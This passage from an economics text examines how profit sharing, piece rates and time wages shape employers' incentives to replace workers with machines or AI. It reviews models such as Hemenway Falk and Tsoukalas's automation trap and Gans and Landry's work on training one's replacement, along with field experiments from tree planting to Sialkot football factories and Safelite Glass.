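| Three quarters of revenue to the workers together | $0 |

In the fourth contract, a departing worker's quarter of the profit goes to the employer instead of the other worker. The employer would install a machine that costs $25 an hour to replace a worker who earns $24 an hour, because the remaining worker bears a quarter of the extra cost. A profit-sharing scheme that pays each person a fixed fraction can therefore encourage replacement more than a time wage does.

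Under the revenue share, the employer has no motive to cut staff without raising output, because the workers receive $48 an hour between them whether there are two of them or one. The workers have the motive instead. If the fast worker could replace the slow one with the machine, which rents for $18 an hour, they would collect the whole $48 and be $6 an hour better off after paying the rent.

All these comparisons hold the base wage fixed. In *Profit Sharing and Outsourcing Under Labor Market Imperfection*, König and Koskela (2011) model a union that sets the base wage and a firm that can outsource work. Profit sharing makes workers try harder, but its effect on the base wage is ambiguous. The profit share lowers the wage by partly substituting for it, while changes in effort and in the firm's demand for labour raise it. The effect on outsourcing is therefore ambiguous too. The same would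 probably apply to automation, since a higher base wage makes machines more attractive.

### Whether sharing deters investment

A contract that discourages replacing workers can also discourage investments that help everyone. Economists have long made this objection to sharecropping, in which a farmer pays the landowner a fraction of the crop. Whoever pays for an improvement receives only part of the extra harvest.

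Suppose the workshop's assisting tool costs $25 an hour and adds $40 an hour to revenue, for a net gain of $15. Under the revenue share, the employer would keep only $10 of the extra revenue and would not buy the tool. An employer who gives workers half of profit without first deducting the tool's cost would not buy it either, because they would keep $20 and pay $25. If the contract deducts the cost first, the employer keeps half of the $15 and buys the tool. Profit sharing with this deduction therefore discourages replacement but still lets the employer gain from any tool that adds more revenue than it costs, although the employer keeps only half of that gain.

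Pedersen, in *Profit Sharing, Employment and Investment*, finds the same distinction in a model of the whole economy. For the same pay, firms that share gross profit end up with less capital in the long run than firms that pay wages. Sharing cash flow, which is what remains after investment spending, avoids this reduction.

Weitzman replied that pay terms adjust during a machine's life, so the objection applies only if they stay fixed. A firm that has to pay the going rate under either system will invest up to the same point, where the return on an extra machine equals the interest rate. He added that sharing would encourage investment by keeping the economy closer to full capacity, and that governments could correct any shortfall with interest rates or tax credits.

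Jerger and Michaelis (1999) reach a similar conclusion in *Profit Sharing, Capital Formation and the NAIRU*, using a model in which firms choose how much capital to hold. Moving from fixed wages to profit sharing lowers unemployment in their model, and they reject the criticism that profit sharing deters investment.

If Weitzman's reply is right, however, sharing also gives workers less protection against replacement. Suppose the $18 machine lasts five years, and the workshop resets its pay terms after the first year so that the remaining worker again earns the going rate of $24. In the first year, the employer loses $1 an hour by replacing the slow worker. From the second year on, the employer pays $24 to the fast worker and $18 for the machine, which leaves $22 an hour instead of $16. The gain averages $4.60 an hour over the five years, so an employer who foresees this buys the machine.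 The base wage is therefore the right figure to compare with the machine's cost only while the contract's terms are fixed, and over the machine's whole life the right figure is closer to full pay.

Workers with bargaining power may also renegotiate the terms in their favour. Once a firm has bought a machine it cannot resell, workers can demand part of the return, and a firm that expects this invests less. Economists call this the hold-up problem. According to IZA World of Labor's *Unions and investment in intangible capital*, the problem is worst where firms and unions cannot commit to long contracts, and milder where firms can recover their capital costs before sharing what is left. A rule that deducts machine costs first is therefore useful even in a firm without a formal profit-sharing scheme.

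### When all firms replace workers at once

An employer who lays off a worker also loses a little business, because the worker has less to spend. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, build a model in which this effect leads competing firms to automate more than is good even for their owners. They then ask whether profit sharing would help.

The model has N identical firms that sell the same product. Each decides what fraction a of its tasks to give to AI. A task costs w if a person does it and c if AI does, so automating it saves s = w − c. Automation gets harder as it spreads, which adds a cost of ka²/2 per task in the firm. Displaced workers recover a fraction η of their lost income from new jobs or transfers. Workers spend a fraction m of their income on the industry's product, while owners spend none of theirs on it. (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas write λ for m,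 but λ here remains the workers' share of profit.) The industry therefore loses sales worth

ℓ = m(1 − η)w

for each automated task. Because the firms share the market equally, the one that automated the task bears only ℓ ÷ N of this loss. It stops automating when the saving no longer covers its own share of the lost sales and the rising difficulty:

a = (s − ℓ ÷ N) ÷ k

If the firms could act together to maximise their joint profit, they would count the whole loss:

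a = (s − ℓ) ÷ k

With seven firms and w = 1, c = 0.3, k = 1, m = 0.5 and η = 0.3, automating a task saves a firm 0.7 but reduces sales across all firms by 0.35, of which that firm loses only 0.05. Each firm therefore automates 65 per cent of its tasks, although 35 per cent would maximise their combined profit. Automation raises profit by about 0.061 per task at 35 per cent but only 0.016 at 65 per cent, so competition eliminates nearly three quarters of the possible gain. No firm can avoid this by automating less, because it would still lose sales when its rivals automate.

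The joint optimum of 35 per cent counts only owners' profits. Automating the first task reduces workers' income by 0.70 and raises owners' profits by 0.35, so anyone who valued a dollar for workers at least half as much as a dollar for owners would not want the firms to automate at all.

When workers receive a fraction λ of profit, they spend part of it on the industry's product. A fall in sales then lowers profits, which lowers workers' income and reduces sales again, so each firm loses more by automating. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas prove that the formula for competing firms still holds, except that N becomes

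N − mλ(N − 1)

If workers received all the profit, the seven firms would behave as if there were four. Each would bear 0.0875 of the lost sales per task instead of 0.05, and the automated share would fall from 65 per cent to about 61. If workers received half the profit, the share would be about 64 per cent. Full profit sharing is the limit of what the scheme could achieve, since owners who kept nothing would have no reason to care about profit.

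No firm would adopt the scheme voluntarily, so the government would have to require it. Each dollar a firm gives to workers brings 50 cents of spending to the industry, and the firm gets back one seventh of that, or about 7 cents. In the model, a tax on automation would work better. A tax of ℓ(1 − 1 ÷ N), or 0.30 per task, would reduce automation to 35 per cent.

Profit sharing does so little here partly because workers receive the profits on top of an unchanged wage. A machine therefore still saves the firm the full wage of 1, and sharing can affect the decision to automate only through demand. Weitzman's version would lower the base wage. If that wage fell from 1 to 0.8 and a profit share made up the difference, the saving per task would fall from 0.7 to 0.5, and by the same formulas firms would automate roughly 45 per cent of their tasks. This would reduce automation several times as much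 as giving workers all the profit, but only until the terms of pay adjusted.

In the model, the case for any intervention depends on the assumption that the lost spending does not come back. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that owners' extra income goes to luxuries or savings, and that mass-market firms cannot quickly switch to making what owners buy. If displaced workers found better-paid jobs, η would exceed 1, and competing firms would automate too little instead of too much.

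### Workers who train their replacement

In the models so far, a machine is ready to use once the firm pays for it, but many AI systems first have to learn a job from someone who does it. In April 2026, Meta installed software that recorded employees' keystrokes, mouse movements and screens to train its AI, while it was cutting about 10 per cent of its workforce. More than 1,600 employees signed a petition against the programme, and Meta had scaled it back by June. Gans and Landry (2026), in *Training Your Replacement*, use the episode to introduce a model of what a firm must pay workers whose jobs its AI is learning.

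The argument starts from a theory that Carl Shapiro and Joseph Stiglitz published in 1984. If a firm catches slackers only occasionally, it has to make the job worth more than the worker's alternatives, so that the worker loses something by being dismissed. Suppose slacking for a month saves a worker effort worth $1,000 and carries a 10 per cent risk of dismissal. To deter slacking, the job must be worth at least $10,000 more to the worker than losing it. Economists call this extra value a rent.

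Now suppose that each month of normal work also has a 5 per cent chance of completing the AI's training, which ends the job. A slacker teaches the system nothing. Slacking therefore raises the monthly risk of losing the job only from 5 per cent to 10, and the rent has to double to $20,000 to keep the worker honest. In symbols, with all rates per month, the rent must be at least

effort saved ÷ (rate of catching slackers − rate at which training finishes)

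Workers the firm hires to train the system are better off than they would have been without it, even though it will replace them.

Gans and Landry conclude that a firm may pay a worker more than the worker produces, because the worker is also building an asset for the firm. But if the AI system learns quickly, the required pay may be so high that the firm hires nobody. In that case, AI eliminates the job without ever having learned to do it.

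Workers can also obstruct training by producing as usual but hiding data the system needs, for instance by talking to customers on unrecorded channels or leaving exceptions unlabelled. In a survey by Cullen, Li and Li that Gans and Landry cite, 91 per cent of full-time American workers named at least one thing they could do to limit the data their employer records about their work. In the example, obstruction removes the 5 per cent monthly risk that training finishes. If the firm catches obstruction only 4 per cent of the time, obstructing is safer for workers, so the firm has to slow training until that risk is 4 per cent. The speed of automation then depends on both the technology and how well the firm can monitor its workers.

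In the model, a bonus on completion solves the problem. If the firm promises $10,000 when training finishes, the worker gives up a job with a rent of $10,000 but receives the same amount in cash, and so loses nothing. The rent can return to $10,000, the worker has no reason to obstruct the training, and the firm can train the system as fast as the technology allows. A smaller bonus helps less because it replaces only part of the lost rent.

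Workers have reason to doubt the promise, because the firm can save money by denying that a particular person's cooperation completed the system. Amanda Kahlow, the founder of the AI company 1mind, told Marr (2025) about a similar offer. Employees who build an agent that does everything they do, but better, would have their company shares vest early and could move on to other work. An offer of shares is more credible if the contract specifies how the firm will judge the agent.

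Ordinary output pay can ease this problem or worsen it, depending on the rate. If the firm could count output and pay a piece rate that only just matched the worker's alternatives, slackers would earn nothing and the job would carry no rent, so the worker would lose nothing when training finished. But a generous piece rate gives workers more to lose, and it doesn't penalise obstruction, because a worker who obstructs produces as much as one who cooperates.

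*Incentives for Digital Twins* (Wu and Sundararajan, 2025) considers workers who train an AI copy of their own style of work. The copy can help the worker produce better work more efficiently, but it may eventually replace them. According to Gans and Landry, the worker in that model invests in the copy before the firm offers a contract, whereas in their own model the system learns from someone the firm has already hired.

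### Replacing workers to avoid paying incentives

A firm may want to replace a worker with a machine even if the machine costs as much as the worker's effort. *Artificial Intelligence in Team Dynamics* (Cheng, Dogan and Yildirim, 2025) isolates this motive by assuming that AI and people have the same cost of effort and differ only in that AI always does the work. In the model, the employer sees whether a joint project succeeds but not who worked, so it pays each person a bonus for success.

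Suppose three people work in sequence on a project that succeeds only if all three of their tasks succeed. Effort costs each of them $21. A task always succeeds if its worker makes an effort, and succeeds half the time otherwise. Each worker can see whether the previous one made an effort. If one slacks, everyone after that person slacks too, because their effort is now less likely to result in a successful project.

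If the first worker slacks, the project's chance of success drops to one in eight. A $24 bonus is enough to prevent this, because slacking would earn the worker an expected $3 (an eighth of $24), the same as working would after subtracting $21 for effort. If the second worker slacks, the chance is one in four, so the bonus has to be $28. If the third worker slacks, no worker comes after, so the chance is one in two and the bonus has to be $42. In total, the employer pays $94 for effort that costs the workers $63.

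Replacing the third worker with AI saves $21, the difference between $42 and the cost of the AI. But the AI works even when the people before it have slacked, so slacking does less damage, and the first worker's bonus has to rise to $28 and the second's to $42. This cuts the net saving to $3. Replacing the middle worker is worse because it breaks the chain of observation and raises the total to $105.

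| Who does the work | Employer's cost |
|---|---|
| Three people | $94 |
| AI replaces the first or the last worker | $91 |
| AI replaces the middle worker | $105 |
| AI replaces the first worker 45% of the time and the last 55% | $89.59 |

The cheapest plan is to put AI in either the first or the last position at random, without telling anyone which colleague is an AI. Cheng and colleagues show that some randomisation is always best in their model and that, in teams of three, the middle worker always keeps the job. In a firm, this might mean using AI on some projects or shifts instead of dismissing people. The last worker's bonus stays at $42, but that worker earns it less than half the time. The other two get larger bonuses when they work. Managers who replaced only the highest-paid worker would save $3 instead of $4.41.

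Cheng and colleagues also find that the employer would prefer an AI that can slack. In the example, if the AI in the last position stopped working whenever the person before it had, the first two workers would face as strong a threat as in an all-human team, and the total cost would fall to $73.

Automation can also disturb incentives when the firm does not know which tasks its workers dislike. In *Automation and Task Allocation Under Asymmetric Information* (2025), giving a worker a task produces value and also affects how willing workers are to reveal their preferences. Automating the task removes both effects, so it can raise the cost of getting the remaining tasks done.

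In the three-worker example, the employer would have no motive to replace people if it could see who worked. It could pay $21 to each person who made an effort and nothing to anyone who did not. The team would cost $63, and replacing a worker with a $21 AI would save nothing. An employer who can pay for individual output therefore has less reason to automate than one who must rely on a team bonus, as long as the measure covers all the work that matters.

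## Randomised experiments on output pay and new technology

Piece workers often produce more than workers on a time wage, but a firm's records rarely show how much of the difference comes from harder work and how much from faster workers choosing piece rates. Employers also choose when to change the pay, as Safelite did for the windscreen fitters Edward Lazear later studied. In a randomised experiment, workers are assigned to pay schemes by lottery, so a difference between the groups too large to be due to chance must come from the scheme.

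### Planting trees by the piece and by the day

Tree planting suits an experiment on output pay because planters work alone and trees are easy to count. Shearer (2004), in *Piece Rates, Fixed Wages and Incentives*, worked with a firm in British Columbia that normally pays by the tree. He selected nine men at random from its planters and chose three blocks of land, each with fairly uniform ground. The men earned piece rates on one part of each block and a fixed daily wage on the other, and each man worked the same number of days on both parts. The firm told the planters that it had not yet agreed a price per tree for some of the land, and nobody questioned this.

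Over 120 planting days, the men averaged 1,256 trees a day on the piece rate and 1,037 on the fixed wage. Shearer estimates the gain at 20 per cent after allowing for differences between the blocks. The same men worked under both schemes, so selection cannot explain the gain. The firm also checked the planting and found no difference in quality.

The gain varied with the ground. It was 31 per cent on one block, 20 per cent on another and 8 per cent on the block where planters planted the fewest trees. The firm tries to offset hard ground by paying more per tree, but its manager has to judge the ground in advance and sometimes gets it wrong. The block that paid 18 cents a tree turned out to be easier than the one that paid 17 cents. At average planting speeds, a day on the piece rate paid about $270 on the 18-cent block and $189 on the hardest block, where the rate was 20 cents.

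An employer considering a machine cares more about the cost of each tree than the number planted. Labour cost 18.6 cents a tree under the piece rate and 21.4 cents under the fixed wage, so a planting machine that cost 20 cents a tree would have been worth buying only under the fixed wage. But the experiment's fixed wage was high for the effort planters made under it. Planters should accept lower pay for easier work, and when Shearer modelled a permanent switch to fixed wages, labour cost per tree rose by only 2.7 per cent. On that estimate, most of the extra output from a piece rate goes to compensating workers for their extra effort, and the piece rate protects planters from machines only slightly.

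The sample was only nine men, all of whom had chosen to work for a firm that pays by the tree. Fixed wages covered fewer than 1 per cent of the firm's planting days, so the men may also have treated those days as a chance to rest before the piece rate came back. The 20 per cent figure has some support from an earlier study by Paarsch and Shearer, which estimated 21 per cent from a tree-planting firm's ordinary records instead of an experiment.

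Amouzou Agbe and Shearer (2022), in *Workers responses to piece-rate reductions and increases*, varied the piece rate at a tree-planting firm in the same province. One experiment raised the rate, and the other lowered it but added a base wage. Because of the base wage, this cut differs from the one workers fear in the ratchet effect.

### Choosing between a wage and a piece rate

Shearer's planters had no say in how the firm paid them, so his experiment measures effort but not selection. Herbst (2026), in *Asymmetric Information in Wage Contracts*, measured both by letting people choose. He recruited 3,030 workers on Prolific, a website where clients hire people for short online tasks, to spend five minutes typing out sentences. Everyone received $1 for taking the job. A control group of 302 also earned 3 cents for each correct sentence, which is close to the market price for such work. The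 others could choose either the same piece rate or a fixed payment, set by lottery at between 10 cents and $1.75, equivalent to $1.20 to $21 an hour.

After people had chosen, but before they started typing, Herbst unexpectedly raised the pay of some of those who had accepted a low wage to the full $21 an hour. Workers who had accepted very different offers were now on identical pay, so any remaining difference in their output had to come from the kind of person each offer attracted.

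The table values each correct sentence at 3 cents and gives average output per hour.

| Hourly wage offered | Everyone in the group | Those who kept the piece rate | Those who took the wage and got $21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $7.28 | $7.28 | – |
| $1.20 to $3.00 | $7.11 | $7.66 | $4.62 |
| $3.60 to $9.60 | $6.98 | $7.87 | $6.04 |
| $10.80 to $21.00 | $6.84 | $7.84 | $6.56 |

The "everyone" column shows the effect on effort, because the lottery made the four groups alike except that more people in the lower rows worked for a wage. In the bottom row, 74 per cent took the wage, and average output was 44 cents lower than in the control group. If the whole drop came from the people who took the wage, they each produced about 60 cents less than they would have on the piece rate. Herbst's full estimate, which uses all the offers, is 61 cents, or 8.74 per cent of average output, with a wide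 margin of error from roughly 3 to 15 per cent. In an earlier version, Herbst (2025) put the figure at 6.4 per cent.

The last column shows selection. People who would work for $3 an hour or less typed much more slowly than people who would not work for less than $10.80, although all were now earning $21. Raising the wage offer by 10 per cent attracted a worker whose output was higher by 1.9 per cent of the average. The pattern remained after Herbst controlled for age, sex, employment and experience on the site, so an employer could not have avoided it by screening applicants on these factors. The surprise raise had no noticeable effect on output, which counts against the idea that people type faster out of gratitude for good pay.

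Effort fell less than among the tree planters, who planted 17 per cent fewer trees on the wage than on the piece rate. Typing for five minutes is less tiring than planting all day. Clients on Prolific can also reject poor work, in which case the worker loses the payment and gets a lower rating, so even workers on a fixed payment had a reason to keep up a reasonable standard. Most workers on time wages face a similar threat.

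Herbst uses the results to estimate how many people would work for a wage in an open market. He treats the wage as insurance, and calculates that 55 per cent of his workers would give up some of their expected earnings for the certainty it provides. Employers who cannot tell fast typists from slow ones would offer wages to only 49 per cent, because the workers keenest on a wage tend to be the slowest. The same sorting occurred in the earlier example of five workers, where the time wage fell after the fastest left it. In Herbst's account, this sorting makes time wages scarcer than they should be.

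Herbst uses this result to argue for a tax on piece-rate earnings. The tax would push some fairly fast workers into wage jobs, which would raise average output in those jobs and so the wage that employers could afford. It would also reduce effort and therefore taxable income. He finds that the benefit outweighs this loss when the tax is small, so a small tax could raise a dollar at a cost to society of only 88 cents. However, the loss from the missing wage jobs is small, at about 5 cents per hour of work, or less than 1 per cent of what a typist produces.

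These welfare figures are valid only if people's choices show what they want, and some of the choices were odd. About a quarter of the people who could have had at least $10.80 an hour turned it down, then earned an average of $7.84 an hour on the piece rate. The sums were small, since they gave up 90 cents or more and earned about 65 cents instead. Some probably overestimated how fast they could type, and others may not have bothered to calculate over a few cents. People choosing between a salary and commission for the next year would presumably take more care, and they would still have to pay rent in months when they earned little. The experiment is therefore better evidence that slow workers prefer wages than of how much anyone values a steady income.

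### Speed and mistakes

In theory, whether a piece rate leads to careless work depends on whether the employer can measure care. Heywood, Siebert and Wei (2013) tested this in *The Consequences of a Piece Rate on Quantity and Quality* with 60 university students in Shenzhen, China, who were interning at a data-entry company. The students typed in answers from paper questionnaires. Another firm had already entered and checked the same questionnaires, so a computer could find nearly every mistake.

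A random draw put half the students on a morning shift and half on an afternoon shift. Managers checked 50 per cent of the morning workers each day but only 10 per cent of the afternoon workers. For seven working days, everyone earned 50 yuan a day, and a worker whose mistakes came to light got a reprimand. Then the company switched both shifts to 1.2 yuan per questionnaire, with a fine for mistakes. A worker whom the managers checked received

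1.2 × questionnaires × (1 − 1.5 × error rate)

A worker who enters 50 questionnaires and gets 4 per cent of entries wrong earns 56.40 yuan if the work is checked and 60 if it isn't. On average, the mistakes cost a morning worker 1.80 yuan a day and an afternoon worker 0.36 yuan, a fifth as much.

Under the time wage, the closely checked morning shift made as many mistakes as the loosely checked afternoon shift and typed less. After the switch to output pay, the loosely checked workers typed more and made more mistakes, as the multitask theory predicts. The closely checked workers made fewer mistakes than before, while their output rose little if at all. Their error rate fell by about a third of a percentage point relative to the loosely checked shift, from a starting level of 3 to 4 per cent. A fine of only about 3 per cent of a day's pay was enough to produce this fall.

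The design has two weaknesses. All the students switched to the piece rate on the same day, so some of the extra speed may have come from practice. Comparing the shifts corrects for practice only if both would have improved at the same pace. The amount of checking also varied with the time of day, and people may type differently after lunch.

Heywood and colleagues also asked the students about their attitudes. Those who found the work meaningful typed nearly 700 more words a day and made fewer mistakes. Committed students on the time wage with little checking did about as well as uncommitted students on the piece rate with heavy checking. Careful hiring may therefore replace some inspection, but the attitudes were not randomly assigned, and people may find a job more meaningful because they are good at it.

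In other experiments, too, quality depended on what happened to bad work. In *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, a field experiment with 126 workers in Chinese factories, a piece-rate bonus that rewarded only quantity led workers to produce more at the expense of quality. Heywood and colleagues describe a study by Shi in which workers thinning trees got more done on a piece rate than on an hourly wage, with no loss of quality. These workers had to redo any sampled trees that fell below the standard, so hurrying saved them little.

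In Shenzhen, the computer could catch nearly every mistake only because somebody had already done the work, and an employer who already had the finished work would not need the typists. Researchers choose tasks like typing and planting because they can count the results, and output pay is most likely to work in jobs like these. The experiments cannot show how a piece rate would affect a nurse or an engineer, whose mistakes may take years to appear.

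### Targets that rise with past output

Even where an employer can count output accurately, the ratchet effect may lead workers to hold back effort. Abeler, Huffman and Raymond (2023), in *Incentive Complexity, Bounded Rationality and Effort Provision*, looked for this effect in a large warehouse where workers collect goods for online orders. Each worker scans every item, so the firm knows everyone's speed to the minute.

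The warehouse at first paid only an hourly wage, then added a bonus based on how a worker's speed compared with a fixed target for each area of the building. Output rose by about 12.5 per cent. The firm did not introduce the bonus at random, so this estimate comes from a comparison with a second warehouse where pay stayed the same. Since the bonus averaged about 10 per cent of salary, labour cost per item fell by only about 2 per cent. As with the tree planters, workers took most of the gain as pay, and the employer's reasons to buy a machine hardly changed.

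The firm next wanted the targets to follow workers' actual speed, and it let the researchers run a lottery among 1,294 new employees. In their fourth to sixth weeks, all had the same fixed targets, but half knew that in the following three weeks their target would be the average of their own speed and that of experienced workers. If experienced workers scan 100 items an hour, a newcomer who scans 120 gets a target of 110 and has to work harder for the same bonus, while one who slows to 100 keeps a target of 100.

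Workers who could affect their own targets produced only 0.1 per cent less than the others, and the true effect is unlikely to be larger than 1.2 per cent. Abeler and colleagues calculate from the response to the original bonus that workers who fully understood the scheme would have cut their effort by at least 5.5 per cent. This benchmark is rough, because under assumptions they consider reasonable, the same model predicts a cut of around 70 per cent, which is hard to believe of any workforce. But even the lowest prediction is much larger than the observed effect.

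A second experiment gave 1,447 workers ten months to learn. Each month, the average speed of a randomly chosen group set the next month's targets for the whole warehouse. Members of that group worked 1 per cent more slowly than the rest. This is a weaker test because one person barely changes a group average and so gains little by slowing down alone.

The workers may have understood the scheme but worried about their jobs, or expected to leave before the new targets arrived. To rule out these explanations, the researchers invited warehouse workers to an online experiment unconnected to the firm. The 430 who took part clicked a button in 90-second rounds. For some, clicking fast raised the next target, as in the warehouse, and they clicked about as much as people with fixed targets. For others, the researchers subtracted the earnings of one round directly from those of the next, and these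 workers slowed down sharply. When asked for the best strategy, 44 per cent of the workers whose earnings were subtracted mentioned holding back, compared with 19 per cent of those with moving targets.

People who did well on a short test of whether they could resist obvious but wrong answers were more likely to see the problem. Those who saw it online had also worked more slowly in the warehouse when their speed affected the targets. Further experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, another website for short tasks, identified three features that hid the incentive. The scheme stated the penalty as a target instead of a sum of money, the penalty changed what future work would earn instead of subtracting a fixed amount, and a little randomness in the target distracted people.

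These results are consistent with the factory histories in which workers restricted their output for decades. Workers easily notice a cut from $4 a part to $2.40, and older workers warn younger ones about it. In the warehouses, a formula set the targets, and few workers had been there long. Over several years, they or a union might work out how the targets were changing, but neither experiment ran long enough to test this.

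Abeler and colleagues estimate that the confusion raises the firm's profits and the combined gain to the firm and its workers. Under the existing scheme, it leaves workers worse off by the equivalent of at least 6 per cent of the average weekly bonus. They point out that workers could still be better off than if everyone understood the scheme, because the firm might then set targets so high that nobody earned a bonus. That is true only if the firm has no better alternative, but fixed targets had already worked in this warehouse.

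### A new die for footballs

The experiments described so far changed workers' pay but not their tools. In *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*, Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues (2017) instead gave factories a better tool and found that the factories did not use it because of how they paid their workers.

The factories are in Sialkot, Pakistan, where 135 firms made about 30 million footballs a year. The usual ball has 20 hexagonal panels and 12 pentagonal ones. A cutter lays a metal die by hand on a sheet of artificial leather, brings down a hydraulic press, then moves the die and repeats. Cutting hexagons wasted only about 8 per cent of the sheet because they fit together without gaps. Pentagons leave gaps, so even experienced cutters wasted 20 to 24 per cent.

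The researchers paid a consultant $4,125 to find a cheaper method, but he found nothing. Then Eric Verhoogen, one of the researchers, watched an online video of a Chinese factory that cut pentagons in a different pattern. He and an architect, Annalisa Guzzini, designed a die that offsets neighbouring pentagons by half an edge. They later learned that mathematicians already knew the pattern as the densest known packing of pentagons. A cutter got about 250 pentagons from a sheet with the old die and could get 272 with the new one.

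Leather is nearly half the cost of a ball, so the new die reduces total cost by about 1 per cent. This saving matters in an industry with profit margins of around 8 per cent. The typical firm would save $413 a month and recover the cost of switching in about six weeks.

In May 2012, the researchers gave the die to 35 firms chosen at random. Another 18 firms received $300 in cash, the value of the die, and 79 received nothing. The researchers planned to track the die's spread from the first group to the rest. But 15 months later, only five of the 35 firms had made more than 1,000 balls with it, and only one firm outside that group had.

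### Why the cutters objected

The most common reason owners gave the researchers for not using the die was that their employees resisted it. More than 90 per cent of the firms paid a pure piece rate, which gave cutters nothing for saving leather. The die slowed cutters down while they learned to use it, and they could not know whether they would regain their old speed. Slower cutting meant lower pay unless the rate per panel rose. Many cutters told the owners that the die did not work well, and the owners could not easily check because they did not cut panels themselves.

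The firm that adopted the die without getting one free was among the largest in the city, and it bought 40. It paid its cutters a monthly salary and a performance bonus, so they lost little or no pay by slowing down. This case led the researchers to suspect that piece rates discouraged adoption at other firms, though one firm is weak evidence and a large firm has other reasons to invest in better tools.

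The cutters disparaged the improvement because it slowed them down and they expected the rate to stay the same. Their motive differed from the one behind the ratchet effect, which is fear of a rate cut.

Owners could easily have afforded to raise cutters' pay, which is less than half of 1 per cent of the cost of a ball. Even if the new die doubled the time needed to cut a pentagon, the extra labour would add only 0.16 per cent to costs, while the saving in leather averages 1.05 per cent. An owner could have paid cutters in full for the lost time and kept about 85 per cent of the saving. The researchers' data suggest that cutters eventually work almost as fast with the new die as with the old.

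To test their explanation, Atkin and colleagues ran a second lottery in September 2013 among the 31 firms that had received the die and were still in business. They reminded 16 firms of the die's benefits and offered another demonstration. At the other 15, they also explained to the owner why his workers might be resisting, and offered one cutter and one printer a bonus for showing him that they knew how to use the die. They included a printer because the new panels also require a small change in printing. The cutter would get $150 and the printer $120, each about a month's earnings.

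| | Reminder only | Reminder, explanation and bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 16 | 15 |
| Not yet using the die | 13 | 13 |
| Accepted the bonus offer | – | 8 |
| Started using the die within six months | 0 | 5 |

One more firm in the reminder group adopted the die over the next six months. The researchers estimate that the offer raised the chance of adoption by 27 to 32 percentage points, from a base of 16 per cent. With so few firms, a few unusual owners could affect the result, but it also passed statistical tests designed for small samples.

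The two bonuses together cost $270, less than the typical firm would save in a month. It is unlikely that the money merely helped owners with the expense of switching, because $270 would not have covered an expense large enough to stop almost every firm for 15 months. The effect of the bonuses is harder to separate from that of the explanation given to owners, because the same firms received both. Some owners may have acted because they now understood why their cutters were complaining. In either case, the obstacle was the conflict between owner and worker, and a small payment tied to the right behaviour removed it at several firms.

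Atkin and colleagues suggest that owners may not have thought of offering such a bonus themselves, or that changing a customary pay scheme may have seemed more trouble than a 1 per cent saving was worth. They cannot distinguish between these explanations with their data. Later interviews confirmed that piece rates in the city rarely change. In theory, a firm can correct the incentives whenever it buys a new tool, but most of these firms did not.

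The loss to the firms was modest, at about 1 per cent of the cost of making a ball, but small improvements turn up often and a firm that misses many of them will fall behind. Under a time wage, the cutters would have had no reason to lie about the die, though they would not have been eager for it either, since they would have gained nothing from the leather it saved. A share of profit would have given them a small reason to support it.

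### Tools and replacements

The die in Sialkot was an assisting tool, but an unusual one because it saved material and used slightly more labour. No cutter had reason to think he would lose his job to it. A payment of a month's earnings won over cutters who expected to keep working. Workers who expect a machine to replace them would want compensation for losing the job, like the workers who train their replacement in Gans and Landry's model, and that could be many times a month's earnings.

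The Sialkot firms' pay schemes were not randomly assigned either. Finding out whether output pay makes employers keener to replace people would require assigning pay schemes to many firms at random and following their machinery purchases for years. None of the experiments here did this, and they lasted between five minutes and a few years. Cutters in Sialkot would be a poor test. A few of the larger firms have automated some of their cutting, but cutters' pay is such a small part of the cost of a ball that replacing them saves very little under any pay scheme. A stitching machine would be a much better test, because stitching accounts for about 71 per cent of labour costs.

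## Records of firms and industries that changed how they paid

Company and union records cover longer periods than most experiments, and some document the arrival of new machines. But firms' pay systems were not assigned at random, and a firm that changes how it pays often changes its managers, products or machinery at the same time.

### Paying by the window

Safelite Glass, based in Ohio, was the largest installer of car windows in the United States. After new managers took over, the firm moved its fitters in stages during 1994 and 1995 from an hourly wage to a piece rate that averaged $20 a window. If a fitter's piece-rate earnings for a week came to less than about $11 an hour, the firm paid that hourly rate instead. Lazear studied 19 months of the firm's records on 3,707 fitters, most of whom worked under both systems, in *Performance Pay and Productivity* (1996).

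Average output rose from 2.7 windows per eight-hour day to 3.2. Lazear puts the gain at 36 per cent after adjusting for the month and year, because demand for car glass varies with the weather and with how far people drive. When he compares each fitter's output before and after the change, the gain is 20 per cent. He therefore attributes about five ninths of the increase to incentives and most of the rest to changes in the workforce.

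| After the switch to piece rates | All fitters | The same fitter |
|---|---|---|
| Output per day | +36% | +20% |
| Pay per day | +6.6% | +9.6% |
| Labour cost per window | about −22% | about −9% |

The last row follows from the other two. Fitters received roughly half of the increase in their own output as extra pay. Pay rose less across the whole workforce, partly because Safelite switched its low-wage areas first and partly because fast fitters replaced slower ones on high hourly wages. Monthly turnover rose by about a fifth, but the piece rate made productive fitters less likely to leave relative to unproductive ones. Paid sick leave fell by almost 60 per cent, nearly all because people who took a lot of it left the firm and people who took little joined.

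In the raw averages, labour cost per window fell from $44.48 to $35.23 when Safelite switched from wages to piece rates. A machine that fitted windows for $40 each would have been worth buying before the switch but not after it. However, most of this protection against automation came from changes in who worked there. The slower fitters who left had to find work elsewhere, and their next employer may have had more reason to buy a machine.

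The size of the gain is rather surprising given the guarantee. At $20 a window, a fitter had to install more than 4.4 windows in an eight-hour day to beat the guaranteed $11 an hour, and few did. Rates varied, so some fitters beat the guarantee every month, but many did not, and an extra window added nothing to their weekly pay. Lazear suggests that managers may have become less tolerant of people who kept falling below the guarantee. If so, some of the 20 per cent gain came from fear of dismissal, which an employer can also use when paying hourly wages.

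Novelty is a less likely explanation, because the gain grew from 29 per cent at first to 55 per cent after a year on the piece rate. These estimates do not hold the workforce constant, so the growth may partly reflect slow fitters leaving.

Safelite could control quality cheaply because most bad work soon shows up as a broken windscreen, and the firm knows who fitted it. The fitter had to buy new glass and replace the windscreen unpaid before taking on any paid jobs. Under a second system, a randomly chosen colleague from the same shop did the repair unpaid. Colleagues knew whose fault it was and pressed careless fitters to improve or resign. Safelite could already count the windows each fitter installed, using computers it had bought to manage stock and speed up installation. Lazear concludes that the choice of pay scheme matters, but does not conclude that piece rates are best everywhere.

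### The shoe maker that went the other way

Freeman and Kleiner (1998), in *The Last American Shoe Manufacturers*, studied a firm that replaced piece rates with a time wage. Its productivity fell, but the surplus available to the firm grew. Helper and colleagues describe the change in detail and call the firm Big Foot.

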